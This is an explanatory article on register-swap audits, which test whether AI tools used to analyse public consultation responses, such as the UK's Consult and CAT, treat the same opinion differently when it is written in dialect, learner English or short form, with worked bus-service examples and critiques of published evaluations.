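# Register-swap audits: testing whether AI consultation tools treat the same opinion differently when it is worded differently

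## What happens to a written response, and what a register swap tests

A register-swap audit tests the software that governments use to analyse public consultations. In a consultation, a government publishes a proposal, asks questions about it and invites anyone to reply, usually in their own words. Large consultations attract tens of thousands of replies, and UK departments now use large language models to sort and count them. An auditor words one opinion in several ways, runs each version through the software with every other reply unchanged, and compares the results. If rewording the opinion moves it to another theme or removes it from the summary, people's influence on the consultation depends partly on how they write.

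Register means the wording of an opinion, as distinct from its content. Dialect is the regional or social variety of the language, with its own vocabulary and grammar. Fluency is the writer's command of spelling and grammar, and length is the number of words the writer uses for the same content. Suppose a council proposes to end the evening buses on route 14 and a resident objects. That objection is the seed opinion, and each wording of it is a version.

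| Register | Version |
|---|---|
| Standard English, fluent, short | The evening 14 should stay, because people on late shifts have no other way home. |
| Scottish dialect, fluent, short | The evenin 14 should stay, cause folk on late shifts huv nae ither wey hame. |
| Standard English, less fluent, short | Evening 14 must to stay, because people on late shift have not other way for home. |
| Standard English, fluent, long | I am writing about the number 14 bus, and in particular about the evening service. My view is that this service should stay. The reason is that there are people who work late shifts, and those people have no other way of getting home. |

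All four versions make the same demand for the same reason, and each of the last three differs from the first in one property. A register swap replaces one version with another and keeps the rest of the input the same. The properties can vary independently, though they are easy to confuse. A dialect writer may be entirely fluent, and someone still learning English may write three pages.

### From the response to the report

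A consultation pipeline is the series of steps software uses to turn many written responses into themes, counts and a summary. Two British pipelines have unusually full public documentation. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult. The Department for Transport (DfT) and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. CAT had processed about 200,000 responses by the time of DfT's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

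The resident's objection is first cleaned, which in Consult changes little. DSIT's *Consult*, the official transparency record of May 2025, describes staff formatting the data and leaving the free text unchanged, so dialect spellings and grammatical mistakes reach the model. Other projects change the text more. When DfT used CAT on a transport survey of Kharkiv residents, government translators first put the Ukrainian answers into English, so the model received the translators' register rather than the respondents'.

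Next the software has to find themes, which it can do in two main ways. The older way uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts a model treats as similar lie close together. Clustering then groups neighbouring texts, and each group becomes a candidate theme. A change of dialect can shift the numbers and so move the bus objection into a different group. DfT tried several such methods during development. A language model split each response into its separate points, an algorithm clustered the embeddings of those points, and a language model named each cluster. The splitting might remove differences of register before clustering begins, or it might lose a point.

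Both departments dropped clustering. DfT found that themes written directly by language models gave more consistent recall and offered more scope for improvement. The Consult team tried BERTopic, a widely used clustering package, but DSIT reports that users often found its topics hard to understand and struggled to attach several topics to one response.

In the Consult pipeline that DSIT describes, a model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The software batches responses by label, and a model lists the topics in each batch. Further steps merge duplicate topics and remove language that takes a side. The order matters for an audit because, if the model labels the less fluent version of the bus objection "agree", that version enters the topic-finding step among responses that support the cut. In CAT, by contrast, several model runs look for themes independently,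 each with the responses in a new random order, and further model calls merge the results. CAT also extracts what DfT calls "golden insights", which are themes that only a few people raised but that may matter for policy.

In the next step, theme mapping, the software assigns each response one or more themes from an agreed list. CAT attaches a theme only when a majority of its model runs select it. The bus objection should get two themes, perhaps "evening services" and "needs of shift workers". If a model misses the second half of the sentence, it will assign only the first theme, and the counts will include the objection but not the reason for it.

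The first live use of Consult, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, showed that reasons can go missing at this point. The tool's "No Reason Given" label also covered answers whose themes were not clearly articulated. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Consult used the label 1,086 times and the human reviewers 723 times. The reviewers chose "Other", for a reason outside the list, 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. In 32% of the cases where they added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Some of these changes were reviewers' mistakes or attempts to mark negative sentiment, so not every change means that Consult missed a reason. The evaluation also does not break the figures down by how the responses were written. But because the label covers unclear answers, it is an obvious place to check whether Consult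 treats fluent and less fluent responses differently.

The software adds up the responses under each theme and ranks the themes. CAT calculates a confidence interval for each theme's share by resampling the analysed responses 1,000 times. These intervals measure only sampling uncertainty, so if the model consistently overlooked responses in one dialect, the count would be too low but the interval would be no wider.

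Officials still write the final account in both systems. Consult presents theme counts in a dashboard, and CAT delivers a dataset with a theme list for every response, from which policy staff draft a report and pick quotations. Other tools also write the summaries. One is PlanAI, which Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed for local planning consultations. At first, some of its thematic reports did not distinguish between issues raised in many responses and issues raised in few, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the ministry responsible for local government. About 5% of respondents to Greater Cambridge's latest consultation opted out of AI summarising, and staff analysed their responses by hand.

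### Where officials check the output

In Consult, officials approve or edit the list of themes before mapping, and they can correct the themes attached to individual responses afterwards. In the Scottish trial, four reviewers worked on the theme list and six checked the mapping of every response. But a UK government press release of May 2025, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, announced that departments would soon run major consultations without manually reviewing each response, though officials would still use the dashboard to inspect the themes and how responses were sorted into them.

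CAT's formal checkpoint comes earlier, when officials read a random sample of responses and then keep, reword, merge, drop or add themes. Formal review of the mapping is optional, because DfT judged that staff time is more useful for checking themes and interpreting results. Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026) describes more extensive review, with people checking all AI outputs before policy staff use them. If "all outputs" includes the themes attached to each response, either review has become stricter since the evaluation or the article describes it loosely.

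Sampling limits what the theme review can catch. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, DfT's planning model gives a suggested starting sample of 120, assuming every main theme occurs in at least 5% of responses. If 2% of respondents write in a particular dialect, a sample of 120 would contain two or three of them on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none.

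### How the departments evaluated the tools

The published evaluations compare the themes the tool assigns to responses with those human reviewers assign, mostly using an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also assigned) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool also assigned), and it runs from 0 to 1. If a reviewer assigns both themes to the bus objection and the tool assigns only "evening services", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

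| Evaluation | Responses | Human reviewers | F1, tool against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000, across six questions | 6 | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 analysed | Two groups | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 87,738 reviewed | 125 | 0.816 | 0.710 |
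| CAT, blind test | 9,098 | Two or three coders for most questions | 0.75 | Not given as F1 |
| CAT, live pilots | 720 reviewed | Social researchers | 0.93 | Not given as F1 |

The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, and the disability benefits figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). For CAT, DfT measured agreement using kappa, which corrects for chance. Across ten questions, kappa was 0.52 between human coders and 0.56 between CAT and the coders. But on one question that two DfT researchers had coded carefully, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers and only 0.60 for CAT.

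These scores are respectable for a task on which people often disagree, and they give some reason to trust the overall ranking of themes. But they are less independent than they look, because in the Scottish trial, the benefits consultation and CAT's live pilots, reviewers saw the tool's choices first and changed the ones they disagreed with. DfT acknowledges that this can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion. In its blind test, coders did not see CAT's output and the score was 0.75 instead of 0.93, although the questions also differed.

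The benefits evaluation shows more clearly how much a score can depend on its setting. The Incubator for AI also tested Consult on responses from a campaign website. With two reviewers per response, the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with a single reviewer, the tool scored about 0.86.

### What DfT found about demographic bias

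DfT says demographic bias could enter CAT mainly through language. The tool's prompts contain no demographic variables, but a model may perform worse on slang, verbose answers or what the department calls "poor English", all of which can correlate with age, education or ethnicity. DfT cites evidence for this concern from a related use, the coding of interviews. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) found that models' coding errors were not random with respect to the people interviewed, although the pattern varied between codes and models.

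DfT tested CAT on 3,612 answers to three questions, which came not from a live consultation but from about 1,200 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. It calculated an F1 score for each answer against human mapping, then used a regression to see whether age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language predicted the score. Together they explained almost none of the variation in scores (adjusted R² was 0.001). Scores for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents were less than three percentage points higher than for white respondents, a difference that was statistically significant in the main model but not in most of the alternatives. DfT concluded that it had found no evidence of systematic bias on these three questions but could not rule it out.

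The language result is the most relevant to register. Respondents whose main language was not English, 129 per question, scored 0.01 lower, with a standard error of 0.02. The difference was not significant, but the 95% interval calculated from these rounded figures runs from roughly 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher, so a modest penalty remains possible. Main language is also a weak proxy for fluency, and DfT notes that recruitment through Prolific implies a minimum level of English, so the people whose writing a model is most likely to process badly were probably not in the data. The department adds that its human coders may have been biased and that the analysis did not cover theme generation.

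Consult's evaluators looked for bias only by disability status. The Incubator for AI reported mean F1 scores of 0.819 for respondents who declared a health condition or disability and 0.815 for those who declared none. DSIT states that the themes Consult generates are robust to grammar and spelling errors, but gives no supporting figures.

### Why agreement with reviewers is not equal treatment

An F1 score measures how closely the tool's answers match a person's. It doesn't show whether those answers would change if the response were worded differently. If a hurried reviewer finds no reason in the Scottish version of the bus objection, and the tool finds none either, they agree but the reason is still lost. Members of the public whom DfT interviewed in 2023 worried that AI would be less accurate on responses in poor English, and reasoned that human analysts would be too.

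The way the scores are calculated can hide such cases altogether. Consult's evaluators drop a response from the average when neither the model nor the reviewer has assigned it a theme, because F1 is then undefined. DfT gives the same response a perfect score of 1, though it reports that such cases were rare in its data. Neither system's score therefore falls when both the model and the reviewer fail to make sense of a response and assign it no theme.

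An average can also hide low scores in a small group. If 95% of responses score 0.83 and the remaining 5%, all in one dialect, score 0.50, the overall mean is 0.81, about what Consult achieved on the benefits consultation. Reporting scores by group reveals the gap only if someone has recorded the right groups, and departments ask respondents about disability far more readily than about dialect.

Even a perfect breakdown would leave the problem that people who write differently often have different things to say. In the Scottish trial, the responses that reviewers finished in under five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes to the themes, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and 1.10 changes. The tool may handle long answers badly, or long answers may contain more points and so more chances of error. Observed scores cannot separate these explanations, but comparing two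 versions of the same opinion can.

### The matched-guise experiment

The idea of holding content constant while changing its form comes from social psychology. In *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages*, Lambert, Hodgson and colleagues (1960) recorded bilingual speakers in Montreal reading the same passage in English and in French. Students who did not know they were hearing each person twice rated the voices for traits such as intelligence and dependability. Since the speaker and the passage stayed the same, differences between the two ratings suggested that the students were responding to the language. English-speaking students rated the English recordings more favourably on a number of traits, and so did French-speaking students, even though French was their own language. Human agreement is therefore a risky standard, because people can share a prejudice against the way they themselves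 speak.

In a register swap, the seed opinion replaces the passage and its versions replace the guises. Lambert's listeners judged a person, and researchers who later adapted the method to language models have often asked the models to judge the writer. An audit of a consultation pipeline instead records which themes the opinion received, whether the summary contains it and how much it counted.

A register swap differs from a test that changes the name or occupation attached to a text. In such a test, the auditor keeps the opinion word for word the same but adds "Dr" to the signature or has the writer introduce herself as a bus driver, to measure the effect of stated identity. A department can prevent much of that effect by withholding names and personal details from the model, as DfT does with demographic variables, but it cannot withhold the wording, because the model has to read the response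 to analyse it.

An effect of occupation may also be deliberate. CAT has an optional setting that flags responses showing technical expertise, and a transport department may have good reason to look separately at what bus drivers think about buses. It is much harder to justify counting the bus objection differently because its author wrote "hame".

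## Choosing which versions to compare and how many responses to swap

Before writing any new versions, an auditor can compare responses as people wrote them and check whether short, hesitant or non-standard ones fare worse. This needs only the responses and the published summary, so an outsider can do it without access to the tool. However, people who write differently may also have different things to say, a difficulty that the long answers in the Scottish trial also raised. A study of a Canadian consultation shows how much an auditor can learn this way.

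### Real responses to Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, held a 30-day consultation on a national AI strategy. ISED (2026) counted more than 11,300 respondents and called it the largest consultation in its history. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), a blog post by a Canadian law professor, reports 64,600 responses to 26 questions and lists the models in the department's pipeline for finding common themes: Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Human reviewers refined the output. According to a statement quoted in a BetaKit opinion piece, *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, ISED's drafters then paraphrased some of the pipeline's text in the official report and copied some directly.

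The raw responses are available under an open licence, so an outside researcher could compare them with the official summaries. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) covers two of the consultation's eight topics, Education & Skills and Safe AI & Public Trust. After removing duplicates, off-topic text, answers of fewer than five words and answers with a substantial share of French, Mahajan had 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust.

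The official summary of each topic had six sentences. Mahajan computed an embedding for every response and every sentence, then gave each response a coverage score equal to its similarity to the closest sentence:

c(i) = max over j of cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of response i, s_j is the embedding of summary sentence j, and cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. He counted a response as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. The summaries excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust. These overall rates are almost uninformative, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that threshold however good the summary is.

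In a cluster of responses critical of educational technology, 78.6% scored below the line, as did 88.1% in a cluster expressing distrust of AI oversight. In the clusters closest to official policy, almost none did.

In the April 2026 preprint, Mahajan also compared the official summaries with 2,000 random ones, each made of six responses drawn at random. He reported that the official summaries had mean coverage 9.1% and 8.0% lower than the random ones. However, the random summaries consisted of whole responses, some of which combined answers to three questions, while each unit of the official summaries was a single sentence. A later abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, compares the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. In that comparison, the official summaries have higher observed mean coverage, although the statistical significance depends on the embedding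 model. Unequal length probably caused much of the original deficit, though Mahajan may have changed other parts of the method too.

The later abstract also changes the 5,253 "respondents" of April to 5,253 records from 2,861 people, most of whom had answered on both topics. Mahajan still finds low coverage among critics of educational technology and people who distrust oversight. He adds that text selected from the responses themselves gave better coverage than the official summaries at the same length.

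### The estimates for short and assertive responses

The estimates in this table come from the April preprint. Brevity and rhetorical register were among the main findings in its abstract, but the later abstract mentions neither, so it does not show whether the estimates were confirmed or withdrawn.

| Feature of the response | How Mahajan defined it | Difference in coverage, education | Difference in coverage, trust |
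|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Shortest fifth by word count | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Semantically isolated | The 40% farthest from the centre of their cluster | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| Assertive | Above-median share of words such as "must" and "essential" | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| Hedged | Above-median share of phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think" | +0.003 | +0.014 |

The average similarity between a summary sentence and its ten closest responses ranged from 0.49 to 0.78. The penalty for brevity is small compared with that range, but Mahajan estimated it precisely, with a 95% interval of −0.042 to −0.037 on education.

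Mahajan used augmented inverse propensity weighting, which tries to make groups comparable after the fact. One model predicts which responses are short from their other features, and a second predicts coverage. If either model is right, and nothing unmeasured affects both brevity and coverage, the combined estimate is the causal effect. Mahajan concedes that the second condition probably fails. Education, policy expertise and command of the language plausibly influence both how people write and whether a summary covers them, and the data include no demographics. He therefore interprets the estimates as "structural rather than strictly causal", although he calls them causal elsewhere in the preprint.

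More basically, the models don't adjust for the opinion itself. They include word count, number of sentences, distance from the cluster's centre, hedging and assertiveness, but not a response's cluster or which side it takes. If people who reject AI in schools tend to write briefly, and the summary neglects their view, short responses will seem to be penalised for their length even if length has no effect on the summary.

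Mahajan's evidence on people who answered both topics has the same problem. Those excluded on one topic had 6.65 times the odds of being excluded on the other. He attributes this partly to their writing style, but their opinions could also explain it, since a person who distrusts AI in schools may well distrust it in government too.

The adjustment for length also has a technical problem. As Mahajan describes the method, the model that predicts whether a response is short uses its word count, which fully determines the answer. Short and longer responses never have the same word count, so the method has no matching responses to compare, and the estimate depends on extrapolation. Unless he left word count out of that comparison, the figure of −0.039 is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests.

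The results for assertive responses are also hard to interpret. Mahajan's word list includes "critical", so an answer recommending critical thinking may have counted as assertive, and the education summary mentions critical thinking. He suggests that assertive language helps because it resembles policy documents, and that hedged language may help because summaries are measured in tone. Together, these explanations could fit almost any pattern. He then says in his discussion that people who write directly get lower coverage, which contradicts his estimates.

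The coverage score also depends on the response's own wording, because it compares that wording with the summary. If someone shortened a response after ISED had published its report, the score would change even though the summary had not. Part of the penalty for brevity could therefore come from the way embeddings represent short texts. Mahajan acknowledges that the score may also drop when a summary generalises a point fairly, for example by turning "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The score could also be too high. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, points out that embeddings do not represent contradiction, so "The night bus must end" and "the night bus must not end" could receive similar scores.

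Mahajan's audit of a real consultation gives a good reason to test length and assertiveness. It cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who wrote it, because that requires the auditor to reword the same opinion.

### The effect of changing only the register

The examples from here on use an invented consultation, in which a council proposes to end its night bus and receives 2,000 responses. The auditor selects 200 of them, lists the claims each one makes, and treats each list as a seed opinion. For each seed, the auditor prepares five versions: two in standard English (A and B), one in dialect (D), one in learner English (L) and one short form (S). One set might look like this.

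| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Please keep the night bus. Hospital cleaners finish at two in the morning and can't afford a taxi. |
| B | The night bus ought to carry on, please. Cleaners at the hospital work until 2 am, and taxis cost more than they can pay. |
| D | Please keep the night bus. Hospital cleaners dinnae finish till two in the mornin an cannae afford a taxi. |
| L | Please keep night bus. Cleaner of hospital finish at two in morning and can not pay taxi. |
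| S | Keep night bus. Hospital cleaners finish 2 am, can't afford taxis. |

For opinion i, the effect of register is the difference between two outcomes:

effect for opinion i = Y_i(register 1) − Y_i(register 2)

Y_i(register 1) is what the pipeline does with opinion i when its text is in register 1. Y could be 1 if the tool assigns the right theme and 0 if it does not, or it could be the opinion's share of the summary. Everything else in the input stays the same when the register changes. Statisticians call the resulting change in Y a counterfactual effect, because each resident sends only one response and an ordinary consultation doesn't reveal how the tool would have handled the same opinion in another register.

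This shows what was missing from the Canadian comparison. The observed gap between short and longer responses has two parts:

observed gap = average effect of brevity on the short writers' opinions + the gap that would remain if everyone had written at length

Mahajan tried to remove the second part by statistical adjustment. A register swap removes it without adjustment because it compares the outcomes of the same opinion in different wordings.

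Suppose the tool assigns the right theme to 180 of the 200 A versions and 160 of the 200 D versions. The average effect of dialect is then (160 − 180) / 200, or −0.10. The auditor should also count how many opinions changed in each direction, because the same average could mean that 20 opinions lost the right theme and none gained it, or that 35 lost it and 15 gained it. The second pattern would suggest that the tool is erratic as well as biased.

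Each comparison should change only one property, so D and L stay close to A in length, and D is fluent. If the auditor compared A with a short dialect version, a difference could come from either change or from the two together. Mahajan's regressions suggest that such combinations matter. On education, coverage was 0.069 lower for responses that were both short and unusual, a smaller gap than the 0.126 expected from adding the two penalties. On trust, the two features compounded. An auditor who wants to know whether brevity hurts dialect writers more than others needs a sixth version that is both short and in dialect. The seed opinions should include both unusual and popular arguments.

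### Comparing one rewrite with another

It is tempting to save work by using the original response as the standard English version and writing only the dialect one. But rewriting changes more than register. Whoever rewrites a response, whether a person or a language model, may correct typing errors, put the main demand first, or drop a detail such as the name of the hospital. The comparison would then mix the effect of dialect with the effect of having gone through a rewrite:

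Y_i(D) − Y_i(original) = [Y_i(D) − Y_i(A)] + [Y_i(A) − Y_i(original)]

The first bracket is the register effect and the second is the rewriting effect, and they can cancel out. Suppose the tool assigns the right theme to 180 A versions and 160 D versions, as before, but to only 160 of the originals, because many of them ramble. Comparing D with the originals would show no difference, and the auditor would miss a dialect penalty of ten percentage points. If the rewrites had instead lost details that the tool relied on, the same comparison could show a penalty where none existed.

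So the auditor writes both versions from the same seed by the same procedure, and compares D with A. For similar reasons, Mahajan had the official summary, the other side of his comparison, rewritten in a normalised style to separate its vocabulary from its content.

The second standard English version, B, paraphrases A in the same register, so it shows how often rewording alone changes the output. If D's output differs from A's no more often than B's does, the auditor has no evidence that dialect matters, even if the tool assigned many D versions to a different theme. How large a difference could arise by chance is a separate statistical question.

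Running the untouched originals alongside A measures the effect of rewriting. If that effect is large, the rewritten texts are poor substitutes for what residents sent, and a register effect found among them may not hold for the originals.

### Swapping one response, one claim or one group

The formula assumes that other responses don't affect how an opinion is treated, but in a pipeline they often do. A clustering algorithm places each response relative to all the others, and a summarising model includes only some of the points. Rewording one resident's response can therefore alter what happens to another's. Statisticians call this interference, and it means the size of a register effect can depend on how many responses the auditor swaps at once.

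| Design | What the auditor rewords | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single swap | One response | Would this person's opinion have fared differently in another register? |
| Claim-wide swap | Every response that makes a particular claim | Would the claim have fared differently if everyone making it had used another register? |
| Group swap | Every response from a particular group, whatever it argues | Would the results have been different if this group had used another register? |

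A **single swap** comes closest to the formula. The auditor runs the pipeline with all 200 seeds in version A, then replaces one seed with its D version and runs the pipeline again. Covering every seed in versions B, D, L and S takes 800 runs plus the baseline, before any repeats. Theme mapping may need only five runs, one per version. This works if the tool maps each response in a separate model call against a fixed list of themes, because the responses then cannot affect one another, but it does not work if the tool sends responses to the model in batches.

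Swapping a single response is a poor way to test summaries. Suppose 40 of the seeds mention hospital cleaners and no other response does. The summary includes any reason the tool counts at least 35 times, and the tool recognises this one in 90% of A versions and 80% of D (dialect) versions. With every seed in version A, it counts 36 mentions on average. Swapping one seed to dialect lowers the average to 35.9, and the summary still mentions the cleaners. An auditor who looked only at the summary would conclude that dialect makes no difference.

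When the **claim-wide swap** puts all 40 responses in dialect, the average count is 32 and the cleaners drop out of the summary, an effect the single swap missed. This result is more relevant than the single swap's if people who make the same argument tend to write alike, as cleaners from one part of the city might. The auditor must find every response that makes the claim, because a few left in standard English could keep it in the summary. The swap will also affect any other claims those 40 responses make.

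The two designs can also give different results if the pipeline uses clustering. A single dialect response among standard ones might be grouped with others about the hospital or treated as an outlier. Forty might form their own cluster because they share spellings. That could hurt the cleaners' argument if the tool gives the cluster a vague name, or make the argument more prominent if the tool reports it as a separate theme.

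A **group swap** changes the register of every response from one group, such as 60 residents of an estate, but keeps each resident's opinion the same. Some may want to keep the bus, some to end it and some to have a later timetable. Of the three designs, this one most closely matches a policymaker's concern that a community may lose influence because of how its members write. The result will depend on the group's size, so the auditor should choose a realistic number of residents or repeat the test at several sizes.

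In every design, the auditor should also record the outcomes of unswapped responses. For example, if Consult mislabels an objection written in learner English as agreement, the topics it finds among supporters' responses may change, affecting people whose own wording stayed the same. Each replacement should also take the same position in the file as the response it replaces, because a model's summary can depend on the order of its input. CAT randomises the order, so an auditor would need to fix the sequence or average over many runs.

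Larger swaps provide fewer independent comparisons. If the 200 seeds contain 20 distinct claims, a claim-wide design gives 20 comparisons rather than 200, and a group swap gives one per group. Rerunning the pipeline reduces noise from the model but does not add claims or groups.

Deleting responses can help auditors choose a design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes "knockout tests", which remove a contribution rather than reword it, as one way to estimate how much each contribution influenced a collective statement. The paper concerns software for group deliberation, not government consultations, but the same test can be used here. If deleting one resident's response leaves the summary unchanged, swapping that response alone is unlikely to reveal much. If deleting all 40 responses about the cleaners still leaves them in the summary, the model is getting the claim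 from somewhere else, perhaps from the council's own proposal.

A sensible plan uses single swaps, or their five-run equivalent, for theme mapping, and claim-wide swaps for theme discovery and summaries. Group swaps are worth the expense when the department wants to know about a particular community.

### When length or hedging is part of the opinion

A writer can change dialect without changing what they ask for, but length and hedging are harder to separate from content. A resident who writes only "keep the night bus" has given no reason, so a tool that records no reason has made no mistake. The shortest fifth of the Canadian responses probably included many answers like this, so some of the penalty Mahajan found may reflect how little those answers contained.

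Version S therefore keeps every claim in the seed and cuts only the words around them. If the auditor adds a long version, it can repeat and spell out the same claims but cannot include a new example. People who write briefly usually leave things out, so under this rule the swap measures only part of the disadvantage of lacking the time or confidence to write more, namely the penalty for compact wording.

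Someone who spends an hour writing about a bus probably cares about it or knows something about it. That may justify giving more attention to any additional evidence in a long response, but not favouring a longer statement of the same claims, particularly when the time and skill to write at length depend on people's jobs and schooling.

Hedging is more disputed. "The night bus must stay" and "perhaps the night bus could stay" both oppose the council's plan, but the second expresses less confidence. One view is that the hedge is part of the opinion, so a summary that treats the two alike loses information. The other is that many people hedge out of politeness, or because they are unsure of their English, and mean exactly what the blunter writer means. Mahajan's list of hedges includes both uses. "I think" often adds nothing to a sentence that is obviously the writer's view, while "might" can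 change a prediction.

Summaries already alter the strength of what people write. Using a language model as the judge, Mahajan found that four of the six sentences in the education summary were softer or more abstract than the responses closest to them, and that one endorsed a position those responses opposed. Geist compared the official account of the expert reports, which ISED commissioned separately from the public consultation, with ChatGPT and Perplexity summaries of the same reports. He found that the official account was softer and suggested more agreement. An audit that treats forcefulness as only a matter of style will not detect when a summary makes strong objections mild.

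It is better to keep hedging out of the D, L and S versions, so that all five express the same confidence, and to test hedging in a separate comparison. In that comparison, what counts as unequal treatment depends on the outcome being measured. The tool should assign "I think the night bus should stay" and "the night bus should stay" to the same theme and count them the same way. If a response adds "perhaps", the theme should still be the same, but a summary could reasonably describe the opposition as tentative.

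## Rewriting an opinion in another dialect, fluency level or length

An audit with 200 seed opinions and five versions of each needs 1,000 short texts. People who use a register can write them, a program can insert the register's features by rule, or a language model can rewrite the seed opinions as instructed. Of the studies that show how to do this, only one used responses to government consultations, and those were from the United States. The rest come from question answering, translation, essay scoring, peer review and complaint handling, so they are better evidence on how to produce versions than on how a consultation pipeline will treat them.

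### Five versions of one opinion

The seed opinion in this set contains three claims: the council should keep the night bus, the hospital cleaners finish at two in the morning, and they can't afford a taxi home.

| Version | Text | Features changed from A | Doubtful change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | Please keep the night bus running. The cleaners at the hospital don't finish their shift until two in the morning, and they can't afford to pay for a taxi to get home. | None | None |
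| B, same-register paraphrase | Please don't stop the night bus. The hospital's cleaners work until two in the morning, and when their shift ends the fare for a taxi home is more than they can afford. | "Don't stop" for "keep running"; "work until" for "don't finish until"; possessive "hospital's"; the fare becomes the subject of its clause | "The hospital's cleaners" might exclude cleaners who work there for a contractor |
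| D, dialect | Please keep the night bus runnin. The cleaners at the hospital dinnae finish their shift until two in the mornin, an they cannae afford tae pay for a taxi tae get hame. | "Runnin", "mornin", "an", "hame"; "tae" twice; "dinnae" and "cannae" | None |
| L, learner errors | Please keep night bus running. The cleaners at the hospital doesn't finish their shift until two at the morning, and they can't aford to pay for taxi to get home. | Missing "the" and "a"; "doesn't" for "don't"; "at" for "in"; "aford" | "Night bus" without "the" could mean night buses in general |
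| S, short | Please keep the night bus. The hospital cleaners finish at 2 am and can't afford a taxi home. | Spare words cut; time in figures; "finish at" for "don't finish until" | "Finish at" puts less stress on how late it is |

This set corrects several faults in the earlier, shorter set. In that set, version L had at least six errors in 17 words and also replaced "afford" with the simpler "pay", so it changed two properties at once. Version S left out articles, which made it less standard as well as shorter. Version A had only 18 words, so there was little for S to cut.

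The last column lists repairs to make before the audit starts. B could say "the cleaners at the hospital", as A does, and L could omit a different article. A reworded text still needs an independent check that it expresses the same opinion.

### Who or what writes the versions

| Method | Steps | Cost | Control | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers or learners | Give the writer the claims; ask for a reply to the council; have someone else compare the reply with the claims | High for every text | Low, because people change several features at once | Claims added or dropped; dialect exaggerated to please the auditor |
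| Rules | Choose documented features; set how often each applies; run the program; read the results | High to set up, then low | High, because the program can record every change | Ungrammatical combinations; missing vocabulary; changed meaning |
| Language model | Write an instruction; run it for each seed; check the results | Low, apart from checking | Moderate, because the model may ignore limits | Stereotypes; altered facts; other properties changed too |

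For dialect, the same speaker can often write both version A and version D, so that personal habits of phrasing affect both. This is harder with language learners, because people cannot make authentic mistakes on request. Instead, a learner can write freely from the list of claims, and an editor can then correct only the errors to produce version A.

Rewriting by hand limits the size of a study. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, used a language model to rewrite 504 research papers for a test of AI peer reviewers. They point out that an earlier experiment with human reviewers, which relied on manual rewriting, covered only abstracts. Consultation responses are much shorter than papers, so a council could reasonably pay speakers to write 50 or 100 of them and use these to judge the automated versions.

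### How rules produce dialect

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses 189 rules to rewrite standard American English in any of 50 English dialects. The rules come from eWAVE, a catalogue in which linguists have recorded the grammatical features of varieties of English and how widespread each feature is.

The program first labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Each rule then looks for a particular pattern in these labels. A rule for Colloquial Singapore English, for example, changes "John was scolded by his boss" to "John give his boss scold". It finds a passive verb with a subject and an agent, then writes the subject, "give", the agent and the verb's base form, in that order.

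Other rules make smaller changes, such as turning "I don't want any help" into "I don't want no help". In the bus consultation, this rule would turn "they don't have any other way home" into "they don't have no other way home". This is a useful test because a model that treats the two negatives as cancelling out would reverse the resident's point.

Feature density is the share of possible places where the program makes a change. The program applies obligatory features at every possible place, features that are neither pervasive nor rare at 60% of places, and rare features at 30%. It never applies a feature that the dialect lacks or that the catalogue has no information about. If a long response has ten places for features applied 60% of the time and ten for features applied 30% of the time, the program makes nine changes on average. Halving the probabilities would reduce the average to 4.5.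 An auditor should try at least two densities, because Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that their program may use features more densely than some speakers do.

Making more changes to a sentence also makes a mistake more likely. If each change is 95% likely to be right, a sentence with eight changes has about a 66% chance of being entirely right. To validate the program, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough judgments to report, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. But when speakers judged whole questions from a question-answering test, they accepted only 66.1% of those the program had changed into Indian English, compared with 82.7% for Chicano English, where it makes fewer changes. Speakers then rephrased or removed the faulty changes, which is a sensible compromise between applying rules and writing by hand.

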